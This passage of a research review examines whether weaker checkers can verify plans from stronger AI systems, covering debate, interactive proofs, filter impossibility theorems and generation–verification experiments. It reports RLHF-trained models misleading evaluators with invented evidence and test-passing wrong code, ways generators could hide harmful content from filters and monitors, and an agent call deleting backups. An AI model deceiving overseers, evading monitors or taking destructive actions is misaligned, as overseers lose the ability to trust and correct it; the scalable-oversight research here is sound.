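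Leike's principle also has exceptions. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledges that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member objected that digital signatures work the other way, since everyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can easily produce it. The exceptions don't refute Leike's claim, which was about academic research, but they make it hard to assume that the principle covers plans in general.

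Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, divides research into three kinds by how people can judge it. They can judge some work by a number, such as a model's prediction error. They judge ordinary science with experiments and formal methods, but with conceptual work, such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers the human record fairly strong in ordinary science and weak in conceptual work, because disagreements there persist. Plans could be any of these kinds. Engineers can test a database migration on a copy of the database, but nobody can run an experiment to find out what millions of strangers would do with a cheap fusion generator.

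Carlsmith also notes that when people judge a colleague's research, they often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do it well. That evidence may be missing for an AI system, so reviewers would have to rely more on the work itself. Examples from human research are therefore weaker evidence about AI plans, even if every example is right.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) draws the opposite lesson from household items such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any of them would reveal defects that make life worse and were worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for them, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. One example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air outside and so draws warm air in. Wentworth argues that if AI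 systems did alignment research for people who didn't know what to look for, the results would have similar hidden defects.

One commenter replied that when they research popular products, they mostly find clever features they hadn't noticed. Whether a product counts as defective also depends on how hard someone looks for flaws. With enough effort, somebody could improve almost any product, but a buyer only needs one that is worth having. This seems a strong objection if the question is whether people can delegate work profitably. The comparison is less reassuring for harmful plans, because buyers have also missed serious dangers, such as lead in paint. Still, the fact that people buy slightly disappointing products is poor evidence that they would approve a catastrophic plan.

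A commenter on Wentworth's essay also gave a reason why faster computers might not help. Someone buying a refrigerator can't write down a test that only the one best serving their long-term values would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a certain model was best would be useless to a buyer who couldn't tell whether the proof described those values correctly. Another commenter replied that this has nothing to do with complexity classes, since the buyer hasn't yet stated a problem for a computer to solve. That is a good reason not to cite P ≠ NP in this debate, but the buyer's difficulty remains. Developers who can't say exactly what counts as harm would have the same difficulty checking a discriminator.

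### Counting the proposals that look good

A generator trained to win approval can produce a good proposal or a bad one that looks good. According to the counting argument, the bad one is much easier to produce. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would convince a human reviewer, but far fewer should be both convincing and correct, because correctness is an additional, complicated requirement.

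In one made-up example, 2²⁰⁰ proposals are convincing and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, so a convincing proposal chosen at random has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. Each bit of selection halves the number of possibilities, so finding a correct proposal takes another 100 bits. Selecting harder for a convincing appearance supplies none of them. More careful review would help by reducing the number of convincing proposals, but even if five years of study cut it to 2¹⁵⁰, only about 1 in 10¹⁵ would be correct.

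The argument's weak point is its assumption of a random choice. The same count applies to human authors, and would imply that practically every convincing paper is wrong. The real share is far lower, because people mostly write by a process that responds to the truth, in which they notice doubts and drop ideas that fail. The argument's conclusion is also almost the same for a poor reviewer as for an excellent one, which suggests that it leaves out something important. Its defenders reply that human authors can draw on their own honest reasoning, whereas an AI system might find it easier to fake a chain of reasoning that people can follow than to reason that way. The count can't settle this, because it doesn't depend on how developers trained the generator.

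Incorrect plans are also often harmless. Most wrong recipes for a cancer drug would just fail to cure cancer. A discriminator for harmful plans can let those through without disaster, so the relevant figure is the share of convincing plans that do damage, which could be much smaller than the share that are wrong.

### Plans that no person could check

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more sweeping claim in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that if an output of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would save the world, having people check it first can't make it safe to use. By saving the world, he means doing something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys it. People can't do this today, so a plan that would work must depend on facts they don't know, and they therefore can't work out everything the plan would do. Yudkowsky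 adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct design, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. They could still check that it works by switching it on and feeling the cold air. But this test wouldn't reveal less obvious effects, such as the damage that refrigerants in many twentieth-century air conditioners did to the ozone layer.

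Yudkowsky also concludes too quickly that people can't check a plan they couldn't have found. Factoring is a counterexample, because the factors of a large number can be hard to find but are easy to check by multiplying them. He therefore needs the further premise that plans for changing the world are different. The main reason to believe this is that a plan's effects depend on a vast world that people only partly understand. The premise is plausible for a plan to release self-replicating machines, but much less so for a plan to prove a theorem.

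Christiano calls Yudkowsky's view of verification "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and rejects the idea that everything depends on one enormous act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk. People might be able to check each of these even if they couldn't check a single plan to save the world.

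Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't rule out a discriminator, because a discriminator could in principle judge plans that people can't. But developers would still have to solve the labelling problem.

### Premises the two sides don't share

Some of the disagreement is about how many mistakes are tolerable. A strong version of the claim requires people to accept no bad proposals, although they could reject many good ones because the generator can always produce more. A weaker version is only that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at writing them with the same assistance. This could easily be true even if people still accepted a few catastrophic plans. Wentworth's example of household goods is evidence against both versions, but the 300-plan example is evidence only against the strong one.

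People also disagree about whether the generator is trying to deceive its checker. Those who expect honest mistakes can reasonably find peer review reassuring, while those who expect deception will give more weight to the Underhanded C Contest and want to know how much effort goes into each attempt.

They also disagree about timing. MIRI's list predicts rapid gains in capability that could break many safeguards at about the same time, leaving no chance to learn from a fatal error. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects experiments with weaker systems to teach them a great deal before then. Christiano also doubts that any reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to optimise as hard as possible, and is most hopeful about ones that become smarter alongside the agent, which is close to the idea behind an oversight league.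 Even so, Christiano says that easy verification isn't central to their hopes for alignment.

Wentworth thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about verification, but sees a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI anyway. So neither treats ease of checking as decisive on its own. Researchers could test at least part of the disagreement about checking by planting flaws of known severity in plans, recording how long each one took to hide, and measuring how long checkers need to find them with and without help. This wouldn't cover flaws that the researchers didn't know how to plant.

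## Mathematical results on what a weaker checker can verify

Comparisons with research papers and refrigerators don't settle the dispute about checking. Mathematical proofs can settle narrower questions, because a proof can cover every possible checker of a certain kind, including those nobody has built. Some proofs show that a perfect checker is impossible, and others show how a weak checker can catch a far more powerful liar. How much either kind of proof matters for AI plans depends on whether its assumptions hold for those plans.

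### Rice's theorem and the endless supervisors

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever delete a file, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For any program X, one can write a second program that runs X in isolation and then deletes a file. It deletes a file exactly when X halts, so a perfect checker for file deletion could also determine which programs halt, which is impossible.

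*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that supervise one another. A supervisor that examines only part of a system's behaviour can miss a violation in the rest. To represent everything the system might do, the supervisor must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program. That makes the supervisor a general system too, and no algorithm can certify in advance that it will keep judging correctly as it modifies itself. Any further supervisor added to check it has the same problem. The top supervisor has no supervisor of its own, and every certificate below depends on it.

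This argument is narrower than it seems. "General" here means Turing-complete and self-modifying, and ordinary programming languages are already Turing-complete, so the argument applies equally to brilliant and dull supervisors. It also assumes that each supervisor keeps modifying itself. Developers can instead freeze a discriminator before using it, at the risk that a generator learns to game it.

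Like the halting result, Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that must answer correctly for every program. A checker can still be possible if it may refuse hard cases or only has to handle a restricted class of programs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impractically long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A discriminator usually has to judge one finite list of actions, which can be much easier. Recognizing that the PocketOS agent's call would delete the backups, for instance, doesn't require solving the halting problem. The theorem matters more when a plan involves running unfamiliar code or building another AI system.

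A checker can also accept a small error rate. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that a changing system could pass every test at every stage and still fail on the first input outside the tests, but the system in this example is built around the tests. If testers instead draw inputs at random and keep them secret, 3,000 passes in a row give 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs drawn the same way. This figure does not apply to other kinds of input, which an adversary would look for.

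### Filters that are weaker than the model they guard

Cryptography gives a more specific reason to doubt small checkers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study external filters that cannot access an untrusted model's weights. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model. They consider this the realistic case, because developers who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

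The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computing time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidate designs, all based on unproven assumptions. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. Roughly, the model has enough computing time to uncover a request that the filter can't detect.

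Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but point out that attackers have exploited cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial. They also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of only rejecting them. If a watermark hidden in text can survive a certain kind of editing, then a filter limited to that kind of editing can fail too.

A discriminator for plans is closer to a filter on outputs. The theorem for output filters is stronger in that it covers even filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the original model's outputs. The theorem is weaker in that it relies on a specially chosen measure of harm, which depends on something no efficient filter can compute. It therefore shows that no efficient filter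 can catch every conceivable kind of harm, but not that such filters must miss lost databases or bomb designs.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee that a small discriminator will catch whatever a larger generator hides. This is weaker than the conclusion they draw, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems don't apply to a discriminator that can inspect the generator's internals, as some of the proposed training schemes allow.

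### How random challenges expose a false claim

The encouraging results come from *interactive proofs*. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier responds with challenges that the prover can't predict. The protocol must let an honest prover convince the verifier of any true claim, and give a dishonest prover only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

Suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The verifier could simply add 0, 1, 2 and 6, but a larger sum might have too many terms. It can do this instead:

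1. The prover adds up the cases for y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 36. The prover sends f(5, y) = 16y + 10, and the verifier checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, for which the new formula gives 58. It then works out f(5, 3) itself and also gets 58.

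A prover who claimed that the total was 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value for almost every x the verifier might pick. The prover must then defend another false total, and the last step exposes it. With 20 variables, the sum has about a million terms, but the verifier needs only 20 rounds and one value of f. If the verifier picks each number from a million possibilities, it accepts a false total with a probability of at most 20 in a million.

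Methods like this work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the verifier had to work out f at x = 5 and y = 3, outside the original four cases, which it could do only because f is a formula. Human judgment has no known formula, so while a lawyer can say whether clause 5 of a contract is valid, the method would also need the lawyer's "answer" at points that don't correspond to any clause.

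An *oracle* is a source of answers whose workings are hidden, and a proof system *relativizes* if it works with any oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no efficient interactive proof with a single prover can work for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, suppose a contract is valid only if all 10,000 of its clauses are. If one clause is invalid and the verifier checks 100 at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the invalid one.

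### Debate and obfuscated arguments

A second prover can show a weak checker where the first prover's error is. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposing answers before a weaker judge. If they disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, the judge can ask both for its state at the halfway point. If they agree on that state, their disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After about 20 halvings only one step is left, and the judge checks it. That step can be a human judgment, so debate also works for computations that rely on human judgment (in complexity theory, it "relativizes"). Debate also suits checking plans for harm, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a plan.

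Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, proper incentives to argue, and one debater that tells the truth. The last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If both models overlook or conceal the bad clause, the judge never hears about it.

The original theory also gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limited them to computations that run in polynomial time. Their method works if the honest debater can carry out the disputed computation. But in many arguments, a debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

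Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a number whose factors aren't publicly known, is prime. It divides its argument into 1,000 parts, each of which states that a certain range contains no factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so the honest debater doesn't know which part is false. If only one part is false, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because that would also reject correct arguments that other numbers are prime. Here the honest debater could win by presenting the quick test, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

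Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as an answer. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can rate each of the 1,000 parts 99.9% likely and still doubt the conclusion. On average, one part in a set like that is false. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't show that any single estimate is badly off.

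The protocol assumes that a correct answer has a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities change slightly. A true claim might therefore lose if the only argument for it is a chain of 1,000 steps that are all necessary. Many claims that a plan is safe seem to have this form, because every step of the plan has to be safe.

### Checking a single prover

Chen and colleagues remove the need for an honest opponent by considering only *robust* computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. To get a false result, a prover must falsify more than that fraction, so random spot checks will probably find a false answer. If the prover has to falsify 30% of the answers, nine checks catch it about 96% of the time, but if it has to falsify only 1%, the verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. The prover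 must also send checksums, short summaries of its record, at the start, which limits its ability to change the record to suit the checks.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer would mean little. Where the assumption doesn't hold, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless reviewers, but it doesn't make the verdict on a plan's safety robust. If five people judge each of 10,000 steps, changing three of the 50,000 answers can still hide the one fatal step. A verifier would need to check about 63% of all the answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three changed answers.

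*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness assumption but gives a more efficient protocol. The prover is an AI model running on a computer that the verifier can control, so the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask a different question. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. The protocol works even against a prover with unlimited computing power and doesn't depend on cryptographic assumptions. However, the guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes anywhere that rewinding doesn't reset, as an agent with access to files or the web often could.

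They tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that took six pixels of an image as input and identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation took a majority vote over many random six-pixel views, up to 67 million for one image. The verifier's chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

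| Views in the vote | Views the verifier checked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier checked about 80 views however large the vote was, but it saved time only on the largest votes. On votes of about four million views or more, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. The multiple was higher on smaller votes because of fixed overhead. These ratios make the protocol look worse than it might be with a real model, because the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance and took almost no time to look up. But the protocol also treated saving and restoring the prover's state as taking no time, which wouldn't be true for a large model.

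The experiment is a limited test of oversight. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the computation was robust, and they acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority from about as many views without any prover. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation does more than take a majority, such as using earlier answers to choose later questions. The reported runs used honest provers, so they measured the resources the protocol needs but did not test its protection against cheating, which rests on the proof.

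### Checking without seeing the data

An overseer may also need to check an output without seeing the confidential data behind it. For example, an employer may need to check an AI system's conclusion that an employee is fit to work at heights, but shouldn't see the employee's medical records. A *zero-knowledge* proof would establish the conclusion and reveal nothing else.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge oversight is impossible for some computations that use an oracle, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation itself. The paper gives the example of a secret drug molecule. To confirm a laboratory result independently, the verifier has to submit the molecule for testing, which requires knowing its structure. Debate doesn't help, because if both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it, and if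 only one does, the same theorem applies.

The difficulty disappears if the oracle signs its answers. A laboratory could digitally sign each result, and the prover could then show that it holds a complete set of validly signed results supporting its claim, without revealing any of them. The verifier never has to consult the laboratory. The signer must certify only genuine answers and keep the signing key private. The method also relies on a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. Chiesa and colleagues prove that as the computation grows, the prover's work stays manageable and the verifier's stays small, but they don't measure either.

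Signatures also remove the need for an honest opponent or a robust computation, so this method could in principle handle the contract in which every clause matters. But the method saves little human effort when the oracle is a person. The lawyer would have to judge and sign all 10,000 clauses, because the AI system can predict the lawyer's answers but can't forge the signatures.

### The missing definition of harm

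All these protocols verify that a specified computation, using a specified source of answers, produces a particular output. For the contract, the computation could be "check that a lawyer would accept every clause". Nobody has written a comparable procedure for plans in general, to break "this plan does no serious harm" into questions people can answer correctly.

A procedure that relies on wrong answers would give a proof of the wrong conclusion. If a reviewer at PocketOS had believed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, they might have signed a statement that the call was safe. The signature and a proof based on it would both have been valid. Spot checks wouldn't have helped, because the verifier would have compared the prover's answers with answers from the same mistaken reviewer.

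A learned discriminator is an exactly specified computation, even though harm has no exact definition. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing methods for proving that a neural network produced a particular output. Such a proof could show that a discriminator really gave a plan a 2% chance of being harmful, which would be useful if somebody might have tampered with the score, but it couldn't show that 2% was a good estimate.

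## Experiments that compare producing with checking

Proofs can establish only what an idealised checker can catch, so experiments are needed to measure how well actual models and people check. Many of these experiments measure the *generation–verification gap*, the difference between how well a system produces correct answers and how well it recognises them.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) separates two abilities involved in checking, recognising that an answer has a flaw and explaining the flaw. The researchers trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, to judge whether a summary was flawed, and to write critiques. The data included over 6,000 questions with summaries, drawn from more than 2,000 passages. They also used four tasks with answers that a program could check, such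 as adding two six-digit numbers.

To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers and used each kind of checking to choose between them. For the critiques, a person or a program first confirmed which criticisms were valid. If the chosen answers are better on average than randomly chosen ones, the model checks better than it produces. Both kinds of checking chose better answers than random selection did, except where the model couldn't do the task at all.

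The models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws when tested on summaries and 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but the reverse was true for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries persisted in larger models. If the same holds for plans, an overseer could get a reliable warning without a reason anyone can verify. But Saunders and colleagues caution that a model judging summaries might recognise the writing style of a careless labeller rather than a flaw.

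*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers but worse than people at picking the correct answer from a list. On seven, both models did. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can check better than it produces and still check worse than a person.

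The effect of the wrong options on accuracy matters more for a discriminator, because an adversary would supply options that are wrong in subtle ways. On one summarising task, GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

### How researchers compute the gap

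Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and makes two independent attempts. Both attempts are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right in the remaining 48%. A perfect picker would choose the right answer whenever there is one and score 84%. If the model picks the right answer in two-thirds of the pairs with exactly one right answer, it scores 36% + 32% = 68%.

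Researchers use "gap" to mean two different things. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures how much better the model's picks are than its single answers, which is 8 points in this example. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure how far the actual picker falls short of a perfect one, which is 16 points. So a large gap can mean that a model checks well or that it checks badly, depending on the paper.

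Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model write 100 answers to each question in several test sets, including MATH500 (maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| How the answer is chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| The model picks among its 100 answers | 78.1% | 43.1% |
| The most common of the 100 answers | 83.0% | 47.4% |
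| Weaver, which combines many checkers | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| A perfect picker | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Letting the model check its own answers barely helped. Taking the most common answer, which involves no checking, worked better. The perfect picker's score on GPQA Diamond is probably somewhat misleading, because the questions are multiple-choice and 100 attempts will often include the right option by luck.

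On both sets, Weaver closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between taking a single answer and always picking a correct answer whenever there was one. It combines scores from 33 models, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It bases those estimates largely on how the models' verdicts agree, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. If several models made the same mistakes, their agreement could lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy.

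Finding one good answer among 100 is also easier than rejecting every harmful plan among 100, which a discriminator may have to do.

### Mathematics, code and facts

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a checker accepts. For example, if half of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points.

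Gains were larger for maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on factual or scientific knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it.

The gain also depended on which model did the checking. The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained very little from checking their own answers but were useful for checking answers from other families. One reason may be that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If so, the gap closed because the generator was already using its ability to check, not because checking had become harder.

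Checkers also accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own answers resembled the ones they were judging. A supervisor that shares a network with the planner could have an extreme form of this problem.

Even the format of the question can reverse the result. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5 models check their own answers to grade-school maths problems. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was −6.09% with a multiple-choice format and +1.79% when the model reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was positive with both formats.

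Long solutions and proofs resemble plans more than short answers do, because one bad step can ruin them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked each step of their own solutions to difficult maths problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught more bad steps than the number of good steps they wrongly rejected.

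The quality of the checker still makes a large difference. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing among 16 AI-written proofs. The chosen proofs averaged 2.48 points out of 7 with a simple pass-or-fail grader, 4.14 with the researchers' improved grader, and 4.62 with human scores. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap models did as well as frontier models at pass-or-fail grading, for 1–10% of the cost. That is encouraging for simpler discriminators, although no adversary chose the proofs.

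A better checker could also improve results on programming tasks considerably. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), GPT-4o completed 35.3% of research-coding tasks in one attempt. With five attempts per task and a perfect checker to choose among them, it would have completed 48.2%. When GPT-4o did the choosing itself, it achieved only part of that gain.

Using a checker to pick answers can raise or lower accuracy. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a checker's picks were right on 87.2% of 1,574 questions about videos, compared with 79.2% for the most common answer. On another set, where the most common answer was already right 91% of the time, the checker's picks were 3.26 percentage points less accurate.

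*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a large gap between producing and checking answers to factual questions, which at first seems inconsistent with Lu and colleagues' result. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. However, random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. The researchers also supplied the incorrect scores themselves, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing.

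Davidson and colleagues also taught eight smaller models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. After the researchers changed the facts, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well. A discriminator with this fault could approve a plan that relies on outdated information, such as an old list of active servers.

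### People as checkers

People miss many flaws even without a time limit. Saunders and colleagues had labellers write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers found these flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight model-written critiques. About the same share of their criticisms were valid (73% without help and 71% with it), so they weren't just criticizing more indiscriminately.

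McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the same idea to code at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques, mostly of code in which contractors had planted bugs. The contractors acted as the adversary, because the team asked them to plant bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this strictly, but the request made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

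CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because some didn't know particular software libraries. They don't claim that CriticGPT would beat the best human reviewers.

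CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. Reviewers who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. This approach works only if people can tell false bugs from real ones, which would be difficult for a plan they don't understand.

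Training a generator on human approval makes its outputs harder for people to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually rewards a model for outputs that score well with a second model trained to imitate human ratings. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training. The outputs hardly became more correct, but people approved more of them.

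| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Each reading question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The trained model learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. In programming, it wrote code that passed the evaluators' tests but was partly wrong. The researchers chose a reward that made such code likely, but they based it on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

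Three minutes is also too short to read most of these passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words. More time might have prevented many of the mistakes, but people overseeing very long plans would also have to judge text they hadn't read in full.

Wen and colleagues then tried an existing detector that reads a model's internal states. In earlier work, it had identified planted misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did no better than chance on the wrong answers that ordinary training had made more convincing. A discriminator trained on deceptions that developers planted could fail in the same way.

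More recent studies have tested people on newer models. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Many proofs had a sound structure but a few subtle, fatal gaps, which the experts found but a less careful reader might have missed. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

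Help from a model can also make people worse at checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document, and those who saw model-written explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. In the OpenAI experiments, the model instead pointed out possible flaws, which probably gave people more reason to check.

### Tasks with known answers

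These measurements require knowing which answers are right or where the flaws are. A program can check the result of a maths problem against a stored answer. But when no person can judge a plan, nobody can compute the perfect picker's score, so neither version of the gap can be measured directly.

Saunders and colleagues studied summaries, which had no stored answer to check against. Labellers working alone found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, while labellers with model-written critiques found fault with 78%. Some of the extra criticisms were minor or mistaken, but others were valid. A discriminator that missed the same flaws as the unaided labellers would have scored perfectly on a test against their verdicts.

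*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain errors that human reviewers won't catch, partly because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct. If so, when reviewers find fewer errors, the research may have improved, or its errors may have become harder to see.

Applying the measured gaps to plans therefore requires judging which known tasks the plans resemble. Some parts of a plan, such as whether its costs add up, are like Sudoku. Others, such as where a cloud provider keeps its backups, are more like the factual questions on which checking helped least.

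## Experiments that train a detector against attackers

A detector, which is a discriminator that passes or flags each output, can do well on a fixed set of answers and still fail when somebody searches for its mistakes. The attack-and-retrain loop repeats adversarial training in rounds. In each round, people or programs search for the detector's errors, and developers retrain it on the errors found. In the simplest version, the generator stays fixed, so it never learns to get past the detector.

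### Injuries in stories

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, ran the loop on the deliberately simple task of continuing stories without injuring anyone in them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the system. The generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier about a ninth of that size then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

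An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, even if the sentence only implied it. No program could apply this definition, so people labelled all the data. The first classifier learned from 166,210 passages, about 10% of which contained an injury, before three rounds of attack.

| Who looked for errors | New training examples | Share judged injurious |
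|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| A language model paraphrasing the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewriting injurious passages with software help | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything they had collected. Each time, they removed as many original passages as they had added new ones, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount. The paraphrasing round used the fact that people could label a paraphrase much faster than they could write a new example.

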